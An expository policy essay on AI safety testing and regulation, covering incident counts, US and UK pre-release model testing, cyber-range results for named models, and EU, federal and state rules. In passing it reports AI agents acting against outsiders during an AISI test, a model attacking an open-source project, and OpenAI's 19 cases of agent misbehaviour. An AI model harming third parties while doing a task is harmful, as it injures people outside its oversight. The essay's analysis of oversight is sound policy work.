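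Growth in use can also make incident counts misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared a public database's reports about self-driving cars with the miles they drove in California. The monthly number of reports barely changed, while the number per million miles drifted down. Neither trend was distinguishable from chance, and the reports came from several places while the mileage covered only California, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that the cars became safer.

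OpenAI's 19 cases have both problems. They may cluster in May and June because OpenAI's agents behaved worse then, because the company ran more of them, or because it searched those months more thoroughly. Many of the billions of runs may also have had no opportunity to harm an outsider, so dividing 19 by all of them would give a tiny rate that could understate the risk. The number of runs with live internet access would be a better denominator.

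Analysts can estimate how many incidents a count misses by comparing it with a separate source. Suppose a company lists 40 incidents and outside researchers list 30, with 12 on both lists. The company found 12 of the researchers' 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. This works only if the sources are independent. Dramatic incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

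A company that searches private records for misbehaviour could have someone plant realistic examples and count how many the search detects. If the search detects 60 of 100 planted examples and finds 19 real ones, it has probably missed about 13 more real ones. Regulators could ask companies to report this detection rate and the number of runs searched with every count of misbehaviour.

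## How governments test models before release

The United States and Britain ask developers for access to their strongest models before release and test them for dangerous abilities. They do this because incident counts would come too late to help them protect their networks from a new model. Developers take part voluntarily in both countries, although some members of Congress want to make testing mandatory.

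### American access by agreement

The main US testing body is a small centre inside NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's order of 29 September, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

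The centre announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. These allow the centre to evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and do other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

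The tests concentrate on abilities that matter to national security. Developers often supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons or network flaws.

NIST gave no minimum period of access when it announced the agreements. It expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements". The figure of 40 is also a poor guide to thoroughness, because an overnight set of questions and a month of simulated attacks could each count as one evaluation.

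### Covered frontier models

A second route to early access comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave three bodies 60 days to design the scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

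They had to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
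3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April. The government could get the model as early as 30 January, but handing it over on 27 February would also be within the order's terms.

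An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget. To see what the time is worth, suppose that an agent needs two days for each attempt at a simulated attack, that testers can run 20 attempts at once, and that they need six days to set up. If every attempt fails, the rule of three gives these approximate upper bounds on the model's success rate:

| Days of access | Attempts | 95% upper bound |
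|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 7% |
| 30 | 240 | 1.3% |
| 90 | 840 | 0.4% |

Thirty days of testing is therefore enough to rule out frequent success by the agent, at least with the set-up the testers used. If that set-up is poor, 840 failures may be little more informative than 40. Testers with 90 days would do better to spend many of them improving the agent's tools.

Crossing the order's threshold affects who gets a model first, but gives the government no new power to delay or prevent its release. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or any other mandatory approval for new models.

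The threshold also covers only hacking, which is consistent with the order's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The threshold would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology, although CAISSI could still test such a model under its agreements.

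The agencies finished the framework by the deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But when the White House announced this on 3 August, it did not release the document or disclose the measures that testers would use, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also did not say when companies would start using the framework.

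### Britain's access and its interruption

Leading developers have let Britain's AISI test their models before release since soon after it was founded in 2023. AISI has no legal right to this access and depends on mostly American companies, which became a problem in September 2026.

Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Kelly reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of such tests (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*,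 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

If a new model can find flaws in federal computer systems, officials can reasonably want to fix them before anyone else has the model. But delaying access for other testers has a drawback, because a second team may find problems the first one missed. Suppose each team would independently find 70% of a model's serious problems, so that together they would find 91%. If the British team gets the model only after release, the extra 21% will be found when the public is already using it.

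The United States seems to have reversed its position quickly. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request. The evidence for the withdrawal is weaker than for the original request because it comes from one newspaper, and the companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment. AISI eventually got Mythos 5.1 and included it in the simulated scenarios it ran after its July incident, so it had lost only early access.

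AISI publishes much more than its American counterpart. It reports results for named models, and when agents acted against outsiders in its July test, it disclosed the failure within a week. The two bodies have also published together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, compared a Chinese model with others. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model that is told about a software flaw can turn it into a working attack. The results include 95% confidence intervals, which many developers leave out.

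By August, however, members of Congress were asking why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports.

### Who can check the testers

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that, as a result, no outside expert can catch a mistake.

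The order's text mostly supports this objection. The NSA designs the tests with the Treasury and CISA, and its director must consult several other officials before making a determination. But the director makes the final decision, and all of those officials work for the executive branch. If the threshold were too high, a dangerous model could miss the early tests without anyone outside government knowing, and if it were too low, testers would waste time on harmless models.

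Critics of CAISSI worry more about political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two unnamed former officials who said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed The Information's report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

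Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to keep new models from Britain. Under the plan, he would help oversee the American testers while his office influenced whether foreign testers could check the Americans' work. He is also one of the officials the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

Critics fear officials could change or soften findings to suit technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI the extra influence and money it needs. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also run the centre since then.

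Neither news report gives an example of an altered finding, and the sources for the new reporting lines are anonymous. But outsiders would have trouble spotting one while the centre publishes nothing. If CAISSI resumed publishing, with exact counts of trials and successes, its reporting line would matter less.

Testers also depend on the companies they test. A developer decides when to share a model and which safeguards to remove, and it could respond to an embarrassing report by sharing the next model later or not at all. Testers may be more cautious as a result, even if no developer threatens them. Private testers also depend on developers to choose them and often to pay them.

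The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) claims that safety assurances for AI rely "entirely" on developers' own tests or on evaluators they select. AISI's published results are an exception, but AISI needs developers' permission to test a model before release, so public funding solves only part of the problem. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests that not all developers want weak testers.

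### Why the tests are secret and voluntary

Hacking tests are harder to publish safely than car crash tests, which are an obvious precedent for a more open system. As the ABC News story points out, the US government crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Crash data does not help anyone cause accidents, but a full account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same. Keeping the tests secret also lets testers use flaws that the government has not yet fixed, and it stops developers from training their models on the tasks.

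Developers would probably share less with an agency that might reveal an unreleased product. The June order includes a promise to protect their confidential information and intellectual property.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks and methods, but not to hide how many models the government has tested, how many were above the threshold or when the framework takes effect. The government could publish this information without helping an attacker, and Congress could use it to judge whether the scheme is working.

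The strongest argument for voluntary access is speed. The American centre went from its first two agreements to five in 21 months, without waiting for legislation. Cooperation can also give testers things that are hard to specify in a law, such as help from the engineers who built the model. A company legally obliged to hand over a model might provide only what the law requires.

Because testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse if it has something to hide or does not want to risk a delay in a close race. TechTarget notes, however, that companies with government contracts might have to participate in practice. Earlier in 2026, the government also went beyond requests and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. Such an informal system can be too unpredictable for cooperative developers while still failing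 to bind reluctant ones.

### Outside assessors and a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as a check on the NSA's decisions. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they already work for the agencies that run the new scheme. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. They would assess models after a developer's request, but the agencies would still make the final decision.

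The research centres, however, depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. They could still catch technical errors, but if they only reran the NSA's benchmark, they would repeat any mistake in its design. They would therefore also need permission to criticise the benchmark and the threshold.

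The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice also matters commercially, because a bank that gets a model early can find and fix its own weaknesses before a rival bank can. Without public criteria, a rejected company cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

Under the clearinghouse proposal, a federal body would accredit private evaluators, collect fees from developers that chose to join, and assign an evaluator to each model.

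Suppose there are ten evaluators. Eight would detect a certain dangerous flaw 80% of the time, and the other two only 30% of the time. A developer that wanted an easy test would choose one of the lenient two, leaving a 30% chance of detection. With random assignment, the chance would be:

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

If the accreditation process also excluded the two lenient evaluators, the figure would rise to 80%. Most of the gain in this example comes from no longer letting the developer choose its evaluator, which should be cheaper than training better evaluators. Strict evaluators would also find it easier to stay in business.

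Opt-in fees are the weak point, because a developer that expects a bad result could choose not to take part. The Federation of American Scientists also bases its case partly on recent Supreme Court decisions that it believes reduce the independence of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse might face the same political pressure, but many randomly chosen private evaluators would probably still be harder to influence than one government office.

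The administration may prefer to give the industry more control. It has reached an accord with six frontier developers and created a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. It would have plenty of expertise and access, but the developers would be writing the standards for their own products. According to The Straits Times, the task force has also told developers to report security incidents, so not everything is left to the industry.

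### Two models and a simulated network

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the models can practise attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that imitates a small company with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest one.

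The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

A policymaker could conclude that the two Astra models can break into a fairly well-defended network without human help. A single genuine success would be enough to show this. The testers planted no route, so the models could not have succeeded just by finding the intended solution to a puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same range are also good evidence of rapid progress.

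How reliably the models succeed is a separate question, and the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. If a model succeeds in all n runs, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is the value of p for which p^n = 0.05. This bound is only 37% for three successes out of three, and 74% for ten out of ten. A careful reader would also check why any runs were incomplete, since leaving out runs in which a model got stuck would make it look more reliable than it is.

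Both Astra models reached the top of the scale, so the results can't show which is the better hacker or how much harder a network either could handle. The results also don't cover other companies' models, which the AI Security Institute expects to test in future. Their absence is no reason to think them less capable.

A policymaker also cannot conclude that any OpenAI customer could carry out such an attack, because that depends on the safeguards, which need to be tested separately. But the result does mean that weak safeguards are more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to use a model against networks like Zero Energy, and its filters stop 99% of them. The ten who get through would probably fail with GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of them might succeed with either Astra model.

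Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in their software, layout and staff, so the success rate does not predict how often attacks on hospitals or power companies would succeed. AISI published the findings when both models were already in public use, too late to inform a public debate about whether to release them. The findings would justify asking OpenAI for evidence that its filters work against skilled attackers, and warning the operators of important networks to strengthen their defences now.

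## How regulators turn results into decisions

AISI found that two OpenAI models could break into a well-defended simulated network, but the finding did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, because AISI has no legal power over the companies it tests. A test result or an impact assessment changes what anyone must do only if a law or rule attaches a consequence to it. A US federal agency can lose permission to use a system, an EU regulator can act against a company for failing to do an assessment, and California mostly requires companies to publish what they found. Most of these rules provide some response to a clearly bad result. They differ much more in how they handle missing or ambiguous results, when someone has to bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

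### A condition of use

US federal agencies must test and assess their "high-impact" AI systems or stop using them, under the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies from these requirements and does not cover national security systems.

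Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put seven practices in place. Before using a system, they must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. They must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that buys a system it can't inspect must still test it, for example by querying it or giving the vendor test data to run.

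The impact assessment compares the expected benefits with the agency's existing process and covers the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

The words "principal basis" leave agencies some room to decide that the rule doesn't apply, much as New York's hiring law does for employers. But the memorandum also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, immigration risk assessments and the detection of benefit fraud. An agency that disagrees about a listed use must put its reasons in writing and publish a summary. This is a clear improvement on New York's law, which never requires employers to explain why it doesn't cover them.

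The memorandum requires agencies to test and assess a system as a condition of using it, but does not set a result that the system must achieve. Suppose one agency's fraud detector wrongly flags 8% of claimants. The agency may well comply if it has tested the detector, described the errors, arranged appeals and found an official willing to accept the risk. Another agency whose detector wrongly flags only 1% must switch it off if it has not been assessed. Agencies are also supposed to stop using a system that performs badly if they can't reduce the risk, but they decide for themselves what counts as bad. A single permitted error rate would make little sense for uses as different as diagnosis and building security, but the budget office could require each agency to choose a limit before testing and publish it.

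The memorandum allows two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them, although agencies should still follow the practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't specify how small or short a pilot must be. Because pilots affect actual cases, some people may encounter a system before anyone has assessed it.

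### What agencies did at the deadline

In April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied with the federal AI risk management deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems, including tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

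Other claims of compliance were less convincing. NASA said its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring procedures were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact systems.

Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant's output is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But an agency that reclassifies a system gets the same relief from the rules as one that does the required work, in much less time.

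FedScoop describes one waiver, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. The scarcity of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that relabels a system or publishes nothing doesn't need one either.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their photographs against a database. The department had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because the department had known about the deadline for a year. The Biden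 administration had introduced similar practices in 2024.

These departments may have done the work without publishing it. The rule's weakness is that an agency has to penalize itself by switching off its own system. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person wrongly flagged by a system can't use the memorandum to make the agency stop using that system.

### A continuing duty on model providers in the EU

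Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models in the EU must keep assessing and reducing the models' risks for as long as they offer them. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it meets the duty in another adequate way.

The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm could occur, runs relevant evaluations, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It then compares the estimate with risk tiers it defined in advance, allows a safety margin, and decides whether to proceed. It reports the analysis to the EU's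 AI Office and updates it when the model or the evidence changes.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and British governments, described the method in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. Researchers begin with historical data on a threat, such as biological weapons, and then measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. A benchmark score is therefore useful only as part of a specific threat scenario. Canal also said that the EU wants several independent checks instead of relying on companies alone, a policy that benefits firms like his.

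The earlier example of a criminal attacking a hospital network shows how a test result becomes a decision under this method. The model raised the chance of a successful attack from 3.6% to 14.4%. Suppose that 50 people a year attempt such an attack, and that safeguards keep 60% of them from using the model. The expected number of successful attacks is:

20 × 14.4% + 30 × 3.6% = 2.9 + 1.1 = 4.0 a year

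If the provider's highest acceptable tier is five a year, it can release the model. If 80 people attempt the attack instead of 50, the same calculation gives 6.3, and the provider can't release it. The test result is the same in both cases, so a regulator reviewing this decision would need to examine the estimate of 50 attackers at least as closely as the evaluation. It would also need to ask why the provider chose five, because the code lets providers define their own tiers.

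Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can order the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

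The main obligations for high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the amending regulation adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The requirement for fundamental rights assessments under Article 27 now also applies from 2 December 2027.

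The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. That is a fair reason not to penalise companies for failing to meet unfinished standards, but a weaker reason to postpone Article 27, since a public body does not need a technical standard to describe whom a system may harm and how those people can complain. During the 16-month delay, applicants harmed by a biased hiring tool have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

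### A missing assessment as grounds for a case

The EU's Digital Services Act has shown how a regulator can act when a platform has not done a required assessment. It requires very large online platforms to assess their risks to society every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission was concerned that the rewards programme could be addictive, particularly for children, and asked TikTok for its risk assessment of the app. TikTok did not supply it by the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days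 later. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments legally binding on 5 August.

The case took 105 days, far less than a study of addiction would have needed. The Commission never had to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone, so nobody learned whether they would have. If the programme was harmless, users lost some vouchers and TikTok lost a product unnecessarily. But TikTok was in the best position to produce the evidence, and it had launched the programme without showing that evidence to the regulator.

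Users had already been making Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, produce sexualised images of real women, and some of children, when the Commission opened proceedings on 26 January 2026. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features. One alleged failure is that X did not carry out an assessment and send it to the Commission before deploying them. X had announced restrictions on editing images of real people before the proceedings opened. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, but if the Commission finds one, it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

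A competent assessment would probably have identified this danger, because apps that produce fake nude images had existed for years. It is less certain that X would have acted on it. A regulator can easily prove that a company has no assessment, but a dispute over a poor one can last for years while each side's experts argue about what the company should have foreseen. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to write an assessment than to write a good one. To prevent pasted text like that in Canada's claims assessment, the Commission has to be willing to bring cases over poor assessments too.

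### Publication in California and New York

California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. It grew out of the dispute over SB 1047, after which Governor Newsom convened a working group of AI experts. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presents SB 53 as enacting that group's recommendations and as the first US law to require transparency about safety plans for the most advanced models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills from New York and Michigan also put more weight on transparency and less on liability than SB 1047 had.

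California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

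Neither law specifies how dangerous a model may be. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but not for writing a lenient one. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. It breaks the law if it then releases one that solves 25%, but a rival with a 60% limit can release one that solves 50%. The rule is useful because it makes promises enforceable, but it also makes ambitious promises riskier. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

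SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model helped ten unconnected attackers kill ten people each, 100 people would die, but no incident would meet the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, left out the words "single incident". A developer assessing risks under that wording would have had to consider the total harm across incidents.

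Disclosure laws are popular with legislators partly because they require little agreement about the evidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks, even as the politics of AI has turned against regulation. But New York City's hiring audits show that publication changes little unless someone can use the information. For frontier models, the most likely users are probably rival companies, researchers and legislators, because an ordinary customer can do little with a summary of a biology evaluation.

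### Power to block a release

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three serious proposals to let the government block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains how the proposals differ.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards,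 and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule would need to specify who pays when someone other than the developer is running the model, as AISI was when Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project.

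The draft's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, which would put the burden of proof on developers. Jacobs describes the emergency power to stop a model in narrower terms, as a response to a serious and immediate danger that the government would presumably have to demonstrate.

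FRONTIER has changed a good deal since July. The original bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All developers of such models would have had to publish transparency reports. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed a yearly independent audit, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the July bill, notes that the bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

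One objection to these proposals is that a government can't use evidence it has no staff to collect. In its critique of an earlier federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that a requirement to test models before release constrains developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. Suppose five developers each have a new model ready for internal use every month, and the agency has three teams that need four weeks per model. The teams can test 39 of the 60 models in the first year, leaving 21 waiting at the end of it. Depending on whether the law treats the agency's silence as approval or refusal, those 21 are either used untested or blocked for lack of staff, even though legislators never voted to ban them.

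A larger budget would help, because the American testing centre's $10 million a year would be tiny compared with the resources of the companies it would regulate. The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two, at least while the number of developers stays small.

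Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of the cyber tasks models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. Regulators would need the 18 months to write standards and hire evaluators, but they could require companies to hand over their existing test results much sooner.

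Some critics think that even a power to block releases can weaken protection if lawmakers design it badly. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. In September, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the first of these requests.

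People who want rules tied to measured harm object that a licensing system would let a cautious official refuse almost any model. Developers would have to prove that a model is safe enough, and a test that finds no problems is weak evidence about the rarest harms. Congress could reduce this danger by defining in advance how much evidence is enough, although the existing science makes that difficult. Or it could make refusals expire quickly unless the government justifies renewing them.

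### Towards mandatory outside audits

California may require outside audits before Congress does. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California wanted to make AI audits mandatory, although lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do. On 7 December, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced bills that include independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package would also create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI.

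An audit requirement would address the main gap in SB 53, under which the company usually tests its own model and summarises the results. But a developer could still pass an audit by following its own lenient framework. California's proposed safety standards are therefore at least as important as the audits, because auditors could then check developers against more than their own promises.

The bills could also conflict with federal law. The Great American AI Act, from which FRONTIER developed, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Congress has not enacted it, and the newer federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

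Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The earlier argument for assigning evaluators at random also applies to these auditors.

### Evidence in public comments

Test results and studies can also influence a rule while an agency is still writing it. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before they make the rule final. They also ask for information before they propose a rule.

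*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence people supplied in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources. Others had warned that businesses might overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic known as information capture.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four, while one from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them.

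Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. That is partly fair, but citations are a rough measure of evidence, because a link to a blog post counts as much as a link to a randomised trial, and a company that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing. The study also can't show who had the most influence. Companies can reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying, and earlier research found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

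About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Of the distinct preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. An agency that ignored preprints would lose much of the recent evidence on a fast-moving technology, but treating them like any other paper would mean relying on many results that no independent reviewer had checked. It would be better to screen preprints by asking for the data and the number of trials.

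Many commenters also cite themselves, and 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues' figures don't support the suggestion in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research. Universities wrote 40% of the research works they cited, while businesses wrote 16%. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. An official reading a comment that cites a company's own preprint would want to know whether anyone outside the company had checked the result.

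Agencies often acknowledge evidence without acting on it. A study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that when an agency cited a comment, the binding text stayed the same about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may cite comments partly to protect a rule in court, where a challenger can argue that they ignored relevant evidence. The government has to give reasons for regulating, but it can usually leave things as they are without compiling any record.

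### The same result under different rules

In an earlier example, a model solved 12 of 40 tasks. The test was too small to show whether the model's true success rate was above or below a 40% threshold for stronger safeguards. The release therefore goes ahead if the government has to prove that the rate is above 40%, but has to wait if the developer has to prove that it is below 40%. The table compares how each type of rule handles bad, missing and ambiguous results.

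| Rule | Bad result | Missing result | Ambiguous result | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency reduces the risk or stops | The agency stops, unless it has a waiver or is running a pilot | An official can accept the risk | The agency, judging its own case |
| EU duties for advanced models | The provider reduces the risk, and the Commission can restrict the model | The Commission can fine the provider or test the model itself | The provider should allow a safety margin | The provider for its assessment, the Commission for its orders |
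| Digital Services Act | The platform reduces the risk | The Commission can treat this as a breach | The Commission can investigate | The platform for its assessment, the Commission for a breach |
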